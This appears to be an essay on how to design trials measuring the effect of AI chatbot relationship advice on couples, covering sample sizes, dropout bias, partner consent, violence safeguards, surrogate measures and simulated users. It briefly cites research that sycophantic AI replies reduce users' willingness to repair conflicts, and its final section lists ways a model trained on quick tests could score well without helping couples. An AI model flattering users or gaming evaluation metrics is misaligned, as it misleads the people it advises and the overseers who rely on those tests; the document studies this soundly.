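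A trial that measured couples only once would need about 700 in each group to detect an effect size of 0.15. Finkel et al. needed only 60 because they surveyed each couple seven times and could compare how its marital quality changed in the second year with how it changed in the first. This reduction in sample size assumes that marital quality follows fairly straight lines. The reduction would be smaller if couples went through sudden crises, as couples who ask for advice may do.

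Both spouses did the exercise in Finkel et al.'s study, whereas Nadia consults her chatbot alone. Finkel et al. list as an open question whether the exercise would work if only one spouse took part. They measured marital quality and give no results for separation.

Other researchers have since tested shorter versions. *A Pilot Randomized Controlled Trial of a Brief Conflict Reappraisal Intervention* (2024) reports a trial with 140 couples who had a child under six. All of them wrote factual accounts of recent conflicts in three sessions over nine weeks, and half also did the exercise in seeing the conflict from outside. Markwell (2024), in *Who Benefits from a Brief Online Couples Intervention*, a master's thesis on the same trial, gives the couples' average ratings of their relationship from 1 to 7:

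| | Before | One week after the programme | One month after | Three months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exercise | 5.36 | 5.34 | 5.30 | 5.20 |
| Factual account only | 5.50 | 5.29 | 5.33 | 5.27 |

A week after the programme, the comparison group's score had fallen by 0.21 points and the exercise group's by 0.02, a significant difference in their rates of change. Three months after the programme, the scores were down by 0.23 and 0.16, so the gap had shrunk from 0.19 points to 0.07. Some couples had stopped answering by then, and the groups' changes after the programme did not differ significantly, so the gap could have shrunk by chance. The trial supports the early part of the Chicago result, but it did not reproduce a benefit that grows for a year.

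Rodriguez, Stewart and Neighbors (2021), in *Effects of a Brief Web-Based Interpersonal Conflict Cognitive Reappraisal Expressive-Writing Intervention*, cut the exercise to a single session of five to eight minutes. They tested it on 716 cohabiting American adults in May 2020, during the pandemic. Some comparison groups wrote about other conflicts, and one wrote about chores. According to the wellness website mindbodygreen, people who wrote about a disagreement with their partner from a third party's point of view reported fewer disagreements and less aggression two weeks later. People who have just practised seeing quarrels calmly may also be slower to call something a quarrel, so it would be useful to check their count against their partner's.

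### How many couples the trial needs

For two equal groups and one score per couple, the number required for 80% power is:

couples per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of couples needed per group, from about 392 for d = 0.2 to about 1,570 for d = 0.1.

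The team can reduce the number of couples it needs by measuring satisfaction before it assigns anyone to a group. Much of the variation four months later will reflect how happy people were to begin with, and the analysis can subtract that part. If the first and later scores correlate at r, the trial needs only 1 − r² times as many couples. With r = 0.8, it needs 1 − 0.64, or 36%, as many couples.

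A correlation of 0.8 is realistic over a few months. Markwell reports 0.81 between couples' ratings before the programme and three months after it. That figure uses the average of both partners' scores, which is steadier than one person's score. The correlation will probably be lower after a year or two. If it fell to 0.6, the trial would need 64% of the original number.

A trial that encourages people to use AI needs a larger sample. If encouragement raises the share of people who use AI by 40 percentage points, an effect of 0.2 among those it persuades becomes a difference of 0.08 between the encouraged group and the control group. Detecting that difference takes 6.25 times (1 ÷ 0.4²) as large a sample as detecting a difference of 0.2.

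| Couples per group | To detect d = 0.2 | To detect d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses what they are assigned | 392 | 1,570 |
| The same, adjusting for a first score (r = 0.8) | 141 | 565 |
| Encouragement that raises use by 40 points | 2,450 | 9,810 |
| Encouragement, adjusting for a first score | 880 | 3,530 |

The trial needs 392 couples per group still answering at the end. If 15% drop out, the team has to recruit 461 per group.

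Separation takes far more couples, because most of them stay together in any one year and contribute little information. With p₁ and p₂ as the shares who separate in the two groups:

couples per group = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a rise in yearly separation from 5% to 6%, the trial needs about 8,150 couples in each group. Baseline satisfaction scores would help much less here, since they only modestly predict who will separate. If the team also had to rely on encouraging couples rather than controlling their AI use, it would need around 50,000 couples per group.

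Couples separate at very different rates. In the German study that Bocconi University describes, 45% of couples split up over an average of 12 years, which is about 5% a year if the rate was constant. Young, poor, unmarried parents separate much more often. In the comparison group of Building Strong Families, an American programme for such couples, 40% were no longer together after three years, or about 16% a year.

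If advice raised separation by a fifth in that second population, from 16% to 19.2% a year, a trial would need about 2,200 couples per group to detect it. A team could therefore save a lot of money by recruiting couples at high risk. But the result might not apply to couples married for 20 years, and a higher-risk sample would need more protection against violence.

### A large trial that found little

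Building Strong Families also shows that even a large trial can leave questions unsettled. Eight organisations offered unmarried parents 30 to 42 hours of group classes on communication, conflict and trust, around the time their baby was born. Staff also gave them individual support and referred them to services such as housing and childcare. The programme cost about $11,000 per couple. The research firm Mathematica randomly assigned 5,102 couples to be offered the programme or to a comparison group, and kept all of them in its analysis whether or not they attended.

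In the survey about 15 months later, only 61% of the couples offered the program said that at least one of them had been to a group session on relationship skills, according to Mathematica. In the comparison group, 17% had found such a session elsewhere. The offer therefore worked much like encouragement to attend, with a 44-point gap in attendance between the groups. *The Long-Term Effects of Building Strong Families* (Wood, Moore and colleagues, 2012) reports what had happened to the couples after three years.

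| Couples still romantically involved | Offered the programme | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| All eight sites, 15 months | 76% | 77% |
| Oklahoma City, 15 months | 81% | 76% |
| All eight sites, three years | 57% | 60% |

The three-point difference after three years was only marginally significant. With about 2,100 couples per group in the analysis, the trial could reliably detect a difference of around four points, so it could have missed an effect of one or two points in either direction.

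Dividing the three points by the 44-point gap in attendance would give a drop of about seven points among couples who attended because of the offer. But the offer could also affect couples in other ways, since 90% of those enrolled received some service, including many who never went to a class. Any effect of the individual support and referrals would then be counted as an effect of the classes.

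Averages for the eight sites also hid large differences. After 15 months, couples in Oklahoma City were doing better on several measures, while the programme in Baltimore had harmed couples in several ways, including by increasing violence between partners. Oklahoma City had a shorter course, longer weekly sessions and larger payments for attendance, and 45% of couples there received at least four-fifths of the course, compared with 9% elsewhere. Couples in Baltimore were less committed at the start, and fewer of the fathers had jobs. The evaluators caution that the trial could not establish whether any of these differences explained the results.

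Two years later, most of the benefits in Oklahoma City had gone, although 49% of children there had lived with both parents since birth, compared with 41% in the comparison group. The harms in Baltimore had mostly faded, and new ones had appeared in Florida. Some of these changes may be due to chance. The five-point gap in Oklahoma City was less than twice its standard error, and testing eight sites at the usual threshold gives a 34% chance of at least one false positive even if the programme has no effect at any of them.

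A trial of AI advice could have the same trouble with model versions, countries or types of couple. The team should choose a few such comparisons in advance and recruit enough couples for them. Detecting a difference in effect between two equal halves of the sample takes four times as many couples as detecting an overall effect of the same size. The team also has to keep the model versions fixed, or at least record the date of every change, because a company may replace a model halfway through a one-year trial.

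Wood and colleagues suggest two reasons why a programme meant to keep parents together might have led a few to separate. Some couples in hostile relationships may have recognised the problem and parted sooner, which could have been good for them. The classes also told fathers to "step up", and men who felt unable to do so may have withdrawn. After three years, 52% of fathers offered the programme regularly spent time with their child, compared with 56% of fathers who were not offered it. Advice that sets a high standard for partners could similarly discourage people, and a rater who read only the advice would probably approve of it.

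### When to ask again

When to follow up depends on which stage of the chain the trial is measuring. Nadia can say after a week whether she apologised, but a rupture takes months to show.

| Time since random assignment | What the team asks |
|---|---|
| Before assignment | Both partners' satisfaction, conflict and safety, and any use of AI |
| One week | Whether the seeker apologised, raised the problem or kept silent, and how the partner took it |
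| One month | Quarrels, closeness and safety |
| Four months | Satisfaction of each partner |
| One and two years | Whether they are together, and each person's safety and well-being |

All follow-up dates should run from random assignment, not from the last conversation with the chatbot. If the advice affects how long people keep using the chatbot, counting from the last conversation would mean surveying the groups at different times after assignment.

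The team should also name, in advance, one outcome and one measurement date as its main test. In the trials of couples, an early benefit shrank in one and a late benefit kept growing in another, so researchers who could choose the date after seeing the data would often find one that gave the result they wanted.

Researchers can keep in touch with couples for longer than two years. *A randomized controlled trial of a 5‐year marriage checkup booster session* describes a Danish trial that began with 233 couples and tested relationship check-ups with psychologists. The comparison group received cinema tickets and a feedback report for taking part. Almost five years later, the researchers randomly assigned 63 couples to have another check-up or not. But they chose only couples who had benefited from the first two, so the later trial cannot show how another check-up affects couples who had not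 benefited from the earlier ones.

### Couples who separate and stop answering

People whose relationship has ended are the most likely to drop out of the trial. Suppose the advice makes no difference, and 100 of 1,000 couples separate in each group. In both groups, 90% of the couples who stay together answer the final survey. Among people who have separated, 80% answer in the comparison group but only 60% in the AI group, perhaps because those in the AI group blame the study for the separation.

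| | AI advice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Together and answering | 810 | 810 |
| Separated and answering | 60 | 80 |
| Apparent separation rate | 6.9% | 9.0% |

The advice would seem to have prevented one separation in four. The usual statistical methods for missing answers might not correct this. Ibrahim and colleagues, for instance, used a method that assumes the recorded data explain why people are missing. It could allow for unhappy couples dropping out more often, but not for a breakup that happened after the last survey and that nobody reported.

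Surveying both partners helps because either one can report whether the couple is still together. In Building Strong Families, 80% of mothers and 69% of fathers answered the three-year survey, but at least one parent answered in 85% of couples. That was enough to establish whether most couples were together, although the researchers had to estimate many missing partners' answers statistically. A trial of AI advice should collect separate contact details for each partner at the start and pay them the same whether or not they are still a couple. If someone ignores the long questionnaire, a text message asking only whether the couple still lives together is better than nothing.

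Comparing happiness only among couples who are still together can bias a trial's results, because the programme may affect which couples stay together. Wood and colleagues made this comparison and found almost identical averages, 8.29 and 8.30 out of 10, but it covered about six in ten couples. The evaluators rated the risk of bias as moderate for this result and low for outcomes they could measure in everyone.

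### The partner's consent and privacy

The trial with 140 couples required both partners to consent and then complete a first survey before it assigned them to a group. That order matters because Tom might be more willing to take part if he already knew that Nadia would not be talking to a chatbot about him.

Requiring both partners to consent also changes who takes part. Someone who would be furious to learn that a partner had consulted AI will probably refuse, and so will many couples who are barely speaking. The team could reduce this bias by running the trial in two layers. A large group of advice seekers would take part alone and report on separation and safety. Where both partners agreed, the other partner would also give their side. Comparing the advice seekers in the two layers would show how unusual the willing couples were.

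Inviting a participant's partner is risky. If researchers wrote to Tom without asking Nadia, they might reveal that she had been seeking advice or thinking of leaving. She should decide whether they may contact him, and she should see the message before they send it. The message could describe a study of how couples get advice, including from AI, without repeating anything from her conversations.

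Those conversations contain facts about Tom that he never agreed to share, such as his debts or his health. The team may need to know whether a reply took Nadia's side, but it rarely needs to keep the full text. It could grade the conversations, store the grades and delete the conversations themselves. Neither partner should be able to see the other's answers during the trial or afterwards, and each should be able to withdraw without the other. Both need to know from the start what will happen to their data if they separate, since one of them might want to use it in a custody dispute.

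### Where violence is possible

Building Strong Families screened couples for violence before admitting them. Each site designed its procedure with a domestic violence coalition or national experts. If staff found violence that the programme might make worse, they referred the couple elsewhere. They continued to check on the couples who joined. When Vowels and colleagues excluded people from the Amanda trial because of risk, they sent them links to support services.

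Screening alone does not make a trial safe, because some people will not disclose abuse in a first interview and some relationships become violent later. Despite screening at the Baltimore site, 9% of mothers offered the program reported a severe assault by a romantic partner after three years, compared with 7% in the comparison group. The difference was not statistically significant, but that is little reassurance when the outcome is this serious.

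A trial of AI advice should question each partner alone and ask them how and when it is safe to make contact. Its emails should have subject lines that reveal nothing about the study. Before participants answer any questions, researchers should tell them when they would have to break confidentiality. Anyone who reports danger should get a quick response from someone trained to help. A separate committee should compare serious incidents between the groups during the trial and have the power to stop it.

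A trial that excludes everyone at risk can't show how AI advice affects people in violent relationships, who also use ordinary chatbots. It would be unethical to assign them a version that might urge them to apologise and try harder. Researchers could instead ask domestic violence specialists to assess the chatbot's replies to written cases, then compare two versions that the specialists consider safe, such as one that lists support services and one that also helps the person plan how to reach them.

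### What AI companies could do

The companies that run chatbots can reach far more advice seekers than a university can. In an April 2026 post, Anthropic proposed using Anthropic Interviewer, its tool for interviewing users, to follow up with people who had received guidance from Claude. Anthropic called the approach promising but gave no follow-up results. OpenAI has published outcomes from its four-week trial with the MIT Media Lab, but these covered users' loneliness and social life in general, not what happened to couples.

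Interviews would provide missing information even without a comparison group. A company could learn whether people had apologised or shown the reply to their partner, and what the reply had left out. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people mentioned that they had also sought support from family, professionals or other sources. An interviewer could ask which advice they had followed.

The answers could still be misleading about how often advice helps. Suppose 1,000 people asked for advice, and three months later 300 relationships are better, 300 are worse and 400 are the same. If 30% of the people whose relationships improved agree to an interview, along with 10% of those whose relationships got worse and 20% of those who saw no change, the company will speak to 200 people. Of these, 45% will report an improvement and 15% a decline, although the two were equally common.

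Random assignment would make the interviews much more informative. A company could randomly give consenting users either its current model or a version it expects to handle relationships better, then ask both groups the same questions months later. It could compare the groups' reply rates as well as their answers. Assigning people a version the company believes is worse than the current one would be hard to justify.

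Such a trial could even be large enough to study separation. Detecting a rise in the separation rate from 5% to 6% would require 16,300 people. About seven in every thousand unique users in Anthropic's sample had asked for guidance about a relationship. At that rate, a company would need some 2.3 million users to find enough participants, or 12 million if only one in five agreed to take part. It would need still more users because not everyone who asks for such guidance has a partner.

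A company running the trial would also be judging its own product, so it could publish its plan beforehand, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, and let outside researchers conduct the interviews and analyse the results. People may be more willing to tell an outsider that the advice went badly. Outside researchers could also approach partners who would not want to discuss their relationship with the company whose chatbot had advised on it.

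## Finding quick tests that predict later outcomes

A trial that follows couples for a year often produces results about a model that few people still use. The AI Security Institute's trial, for example, used a model that was already 14 months old. Such a trial can still help with newer models if it shows which quick measurements predicted how couples got on later. A company could then take the same measurements on its next model within days.

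A surrogate outcome is a quick measure that researchers use in place of a slower one they think it predicts. For example, cancer researchers may measure tumour size instead of waiting to see how long patients live. For Nadia and Tom, researchers might measure Nadia's willingness to apologise tonight instead of waiting to see how they get on four months later.

### When a quick measure can stand in for a slow one

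The statistician Ross Prentice set a strict condition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Once researchers know the quick measure, learning which treatment a person received should not help them predict the later outcome:

P(later outcome | quick measure, treatment) = P(later outcome | quick measure)

Suppose Nadia apologises after using one chatbot, and a woman in a similar relationship apologises after using another. If apologies meet Prentice's criterion, the two couples have the same chance of getting on well four months later. The criterion fails if apologies made after using one chatbot work better than those made after using the other.

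A single measure seldom captures everything a treatment does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They start with people whose later outcomes they already know, and work out the average outcome for each combination of quick measures (s) and starting characteristics (x):

surrogate index μ(s, x) = average later outcome of past participants with the same s and x

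They then calculate this prediction for everyone in a new trial and compare the groups:

estimated long-term effect = average μ in the treatment group − average μ in the comparison group

For couples, s could include whether the advice seeker apologised within a week and how the partner responded, and x could include both partners' satisfaction before the quarrel.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used data from three other sites to learn how people's work, earnings and benefits in the first six quarters predicted their employment over nine years. The resulting index gave an estimate close to the programme's actual long-term effect in Riverside, with standard errors 35% smaller than those of an estimate based on the full nine years of employment data.

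The method needs random assignment, or something equivalent, and quick measures that together meet Prentice's criterion. It also needs what Athey and colleagues call comparability, which means the quick measures predict later outcomes the same way for new participants as for past ones. A new AI model could change that relationship. In their example, clicks predict purchases as long as advertisements are informative, but clickbait can attract clicks from people with no interest in the product.

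Quick data alone can't reveal such a failure, because nobody in the new trial has a later outcome yet. The small standard errors can then give false confidence. They leave out the risk that the assumptions are wrong, as Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, which draws on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities.

### The surrogate paradox

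A treatment can improve a surrogate measure that is correlated with better outcomes and still make those outcomes worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, which are irregular heartbeats associated with cardiac death. The drug reduced arrhythmias and won approval, but later trials linked it to significantly more cardiac deaths.

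Apologies could mislead in the same way. Suppose a company's current model only gives advice, while its new one also drafts the apology. Each model advises 100 people who have just quarrelled with a partner. The new model gets more of them to apologise, but many partners think the words sound machine-written and dismiss them. These are the invented results:

| | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
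| Apologies the partner accepts | 30 | 30 |
| Apologies the partner dismisses | 10 | 50 |
| No apology | 60 | 20 |
| Couples getting on well four months later | 48 | 44 |

In both groups, 70% of couples get on well after an accepted apology, 30% after a dismissed one and 40% after none. With the current model, 24 of the 40 couples with an apology (60%) therefore get on well, compared with 40% of those without one. A company that knew only these last two rates would expect 56 couples to get on well with the new model, where 80 have an apology and 20 do not (80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.4). Only 44 do, four fewer than with the current model. Even among the new model's users, couples do slightly better with an apology (45%) than without one (40%), so the company would not discover the drop by comparing those two groups.

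*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. A better surrogate value must go with a better outcome, the treatment must not worsen the surrogate, and people with the same surrogate value must do at least as well with the treatment as without it. The example breaks only the last condition, since couples with an apology do well 60% of the time with the current model and 45% with the new one. Asking partners whether they accepted the apology would solve the problem here, because an index built on the rates for accepted, dismissed and missing apologies gives the correct totals of 48 and 44.

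The harm in the example comes from assuming that a dismissed apology is worse than no apology. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* suggests a milder result, because readers seemed to treat an apology labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of warmth, not as a sign of coldness. If a dismissed apology left couples no worse off than silence, the extra apologies would neither help nor harm, and both models in the example would end with 49 couples getting on well.

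Experience on online platforms suggests that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe held this view. In 200 experiments at Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months in 95% of cases.

However, the exceptions include changes to content quality, which are uncomfortably similar to flattering advice. Facebook once gave a random group of users a version of its ranking system with weaker limits on clickbait and other low-quality material. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. The platforms were also predicting how much people would use a product, which is probably easier than predicting how two people will get on.

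### Checking a quick test against slow outcomes

Even if couples with better quick scores do better later, advice that improves the scores may not improve the later outcomes. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* discusses how a surrogate can predict patients' survival even though a treatment's effect on the surrogate doesn't predict its effect on survival. One reason is that the treatment may affect survival directly, for example through a lethal side effect. Among couples, people in happy relationships may apologise more readily and also stay together longer. Apologies would then predict lasting relationships even if apologising didn't help couples stay together.

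A stronger check is to compare results across trials. Suppose eight trials each compare two versions of a model, and record the change in apologies after a week and the change in both partners' satisfaction after a year. If the versions that raise apologies most also raise satisfaction most, apologies are a promising surrogate. But each trial provides only one data point, however many couples take part. Large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, yet according to Sigerson and colleagues, many still have too few long experiments to build a surrogate index from experiments alone. Researchers who study couples would have to pool their trials, perhaps in the kind of shared "library" of tested indices that Athey and colleagues propose.

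Chance can make a useless quick test seem to predict later outcomes. If random assignment happens to put more of the kinder partners in one group, that group will have better scores after both a week and a year, even if the two versions of the model are equally good. To avoid this, Sigerson and colleagues describe splitting each trial's participants at random and estimating the short-term effect from one half and the long-term effect from the other, so that a chance imbalance in one half doesn't affect both estimates.

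Any quick test should also be compared with an early measurement of the slow outcome itself. The workshop's participants said it was often hard to find a better predictor. For couples, that means asking both partners after a month how satisfied they are. An early measurement can still mislead if the benefit grows or fades later, as in the trials of the exercise in seeing a conflict from outside. A test that takes an afternoon could be useful even if it is less accurate than a one-month survey, as long as the company knows how much less.

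### Tests of the reply

The easiest test is to check whether a reply considers the absent person's perspective. An exploratory analysis in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* suggests that sycophantic replies make users less willing to repair a conflict partly because they leave this perspective out. But the replies also differed in whether they approved of the user, so the missing perspective may not be the cause.

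Finkel et al.'s exercise for married couples is better evidence that perspective matters, but those spouses worked out an outsider's view themselves. Nadia might benefit much less from reading that Tom may have been worried about his mother. To test this, researchers could randomly assign advice seekers to two versions of the same model that differ only in whether they mention the partner's likely view, then question both partners after a week, four months and a year.

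Another test gives a model each partner's account of the same quarrel in separate conversations and checks whether the two replies are compatible. It is similar to ELEPHANT's paired Reddit posts. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) analysed 72 replies by GPT, Claude and Gemini models to ambiguous social situations. The models usually settled on one interpretation, and they were more likely to align with the narrator when the account was in the first person.

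Real couples could provide better material if each partner wrote an account before either got any advice. Nadia's version would leave out her invitation to Tom's mother and his would probably include it, so a good model might give them different answers. Graders would therefore have to check whether each reply allowed for what the other partner might add. They would also have to check that the advice was useful, because a model could be consistent just by telling everyone to communicate better.

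No study has linked this kind of consistency to what happens to couples. It probably matters most when both partners consult a chatbot. A trial could invite both partners to use one privately, and randomly assign each couple a more or less consistent version. If consistency helps, couples given the more consistent version should be more likely to agree on what went wrong and to still be getting on better months later.

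### Tests of what people intend and write

Repair intentions, such as planning to apologise, are one stage closer to the relationship. Webb and Sheeran found, outside the context of relationships, that changing people's intentions also changes their behaviour, though by less. But this doesn't show that the other person welcomes the apology.

Researchers could close part of this gap at low cost by repeating the live-chat experiment with people in a current conflict. A week later, they would ask participants whether they had apologised, and ask the other person whether the apology had helped. A follow-up some months later would show whether any improvement lasted. They would need a separate analysis for people who had been mistreated.

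A blind rating by the partner would test the message itself. After talking to the assigned model, Nadia would write to Tom about the quarrel. Tom would rate how sincere the message seemed, how well she understood his side and how much he wanted to reply, without knowing which model she had used or whether AI had helped with the wording. In the invented example, such ratings might have revealed the dismissed apologies within days, if the partners were reacting to the wording.

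Researchers who average partners' ratings of messages also need to count the advice seekers who send nothing, because the average can rise when fewer people write. Suppose five of ten advice seekers send warm messages that their partners rate 6 out of 7, and the other five send cold ones rated 2. The average is 4. If another AI model leads the second five to send nothing, the average rises to 6, although nobody has written a better message.

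Blinding also removes something that affects couples at home, where the partner may learn about the AI. Researchers could therefore tell a random half of the partners the truth before they rate the message. The difference between the halves would estimate the cost of finding out. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* offers a possible scale for this. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person, and a cold person, would be to communicate in that way:

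evidence of warmth = warm rating ÷ (warm rating + cold rating)

A score of 0.5 means the message is no evidence of whether the sender is warm or cold, and an apology rated 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one scores 0.8. Apologies scored higher without the AI label than with it. ChatGPT wrote all the messages in that study, including the unlabelled ones, so the difference came from the label, not the wording. A partner who knows how Nadia writes may recognise AI help without a label, so researchers should also ask partners to guess whether AI helped.

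Even an accurate rating of a message may not predict what its sender does next. Wang and Luppi quote a Reddit user who already felt sorry but couldn't find words that didn't sound defensive. Someone who felt no remorse could send the same AI-written message, and their relationships might turn out very differently. Nobody appears to have compared partners' blind ratings with later outcomes. Adding these ratings to several of the long trials would show whether the versions that produce better messages also lead to happier couples a year later.

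### Simulated couples

Language models can also play both partners. One model would play Nadia and ask the chatbot for advice over many turns, while another would react as Tom. Researchers could simulate thousands of quarrels in a day without risk to anyone, but the results are useful only if the simulated people behave like real ones.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who carried out 165 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight, with an AI agent. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 0-to-100 index of similarity to real people, which covers how users write, share information, ask questions, react to mistakes, succeed and rate the agent. Real people compared with each other scored 92.7.

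The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration. They gave all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they changed course without objecting. They also rated the agent too highly. A simulated Nadia with these habits might mention at once that she had shouted and had invited Tom's mother, which would make the chatbot's task much easier. A simulated Tom might forgive her too quickly. More capable models did not necessarily simulate users more realistically, so newer models may not solve the problem.

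Results from other studies of task-oriented conversations are more mixed. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating AI assistants, while *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found both similarities and significant differences. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language model scored the quality of users, and simulated users averaged higher than those in the reference human dialogues (0.851 vs. 0.772). This was partly because the simulated conversations were longer and partly because the simulated users were more cooperative and wordier. A language model's scores are therefore a poor measure of whether a simulated partner is realistic.

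Simulation results could also depend on whether researchers ask a model to predict a person's reaction or to play that person. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with people on whether an argument would change someone's mind. Most models weighed the features of an argument more as people do when they predicted someone's reaction than when they played that person. But when predicting, they also tended to expect that nobody would be persuaded.

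Couples' quarrels are harder to simulate than customers' conversations. *Simulating Couple Conflict* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated couple for training therapists, in which Alex criticises and demands while Jordan withdraws. The models kept to these roles in 70.7% of turns when given detailed instructions for each stage of a session, but in only 4.9% when given just a name and a scenario. Real couples in therapy often show this pattern, so a simulation without detailed instructions would probably make quarrels too easy to resolve.

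The 21 licensed therapists who tried both versions rated the detailed one as more realistic, at 4.2 out of 5 compared with 2.7. But a realistic training tool can still be a bad test of advice. This one had a rule that moved the couple towards calming down after the therapist had tried twice to steer the conversation, which would make almost any persistent adviser look successful in a test. *ConflictLens* (Chun, Zhang and Xia, 2025) also simulated couples' arguments, for people who want to practise handling conflict, but only three experts evaluated it.

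One study, *RELATE-Sim* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2025), has tested whether simulating real couples helps predict if they will stay together. The researchers turned questionnaires from the couples into descriptions of each partner, and had language models act out turning points such as a conflict or a move to another city. They then predicted whether each of 101 couples would still be together two years later. The predictions were right for 64.4% of couples using the simulations and 48.5% using the descriptions alone, a gain of 16 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 29).

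As with Gottman's forecasts, this accuracy has to be compared with the share of couples who stayed together. If 70 of the 101 couples did, predicting that every couple would stay together would have been right more often than the simulation. The questionnaires also contained limited information about the relationships, because the original researchers had collected them to study substance use.

More importantly, RELATE-Sim predicted which couples would last, not how advice would change their chances. A simulation that predicts breakups well may still be useless for predicting the effects of advice. To test this, a team running a long trial could, before the results came in, simulate its couples under both models and publish the predicted differences in satisfaction and separation. If the predictions were right across several trials, including some in which advice did harm, companies would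 have a reason to trust the simulations. The team could also compare the simulated partners' reactions in the first week with real partners' diaries, which would show much sooner whether the simulation was inaccurate.

### When a company trains on the test

A test that predicts outcomes today may stop working once a company tries to improve its score on that test. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where people who are active on day seven tend to be active on day 60. If the platform then sends a notification every seven days, activity on day seven will rise, but it may no longer predict activity on day 60. Each candidate test of relationship advice has a similar weakness.

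| Quick test | How a model could score well without helping couples |
|---|---|
| Mentions the partner's perspective | It adds "your partner may see this differently" to every reply |
| Gives compatible replies to both partners | It tells everyone that both people are partly at fault |
| Raises repair intentions | It presses everyone to apologise, including people who have been mistreated |
| Partner's blind rating | It writes a moving message that the sender doesn't mean |
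| Simulated couple | It uses phrases that calm a simulated partner but annoy a real one |

A company could reduce this risk by training on some of the tests and keeping others only for evaluation. It would also need to start a new long trial regularly, perhaps every year, to check whether the existing quick tests still predict how couples fare. Sigerson and colleagues report that surrogates generally work only for experiments of the same kind, and that even a few long experiments are very valuable for checking them. A quick test developed on a chatbot that only gives advice might not work for one that remembers past quarrels or writes the user's messages, so it would make sense to start the next trial when the chatbot changes that much.
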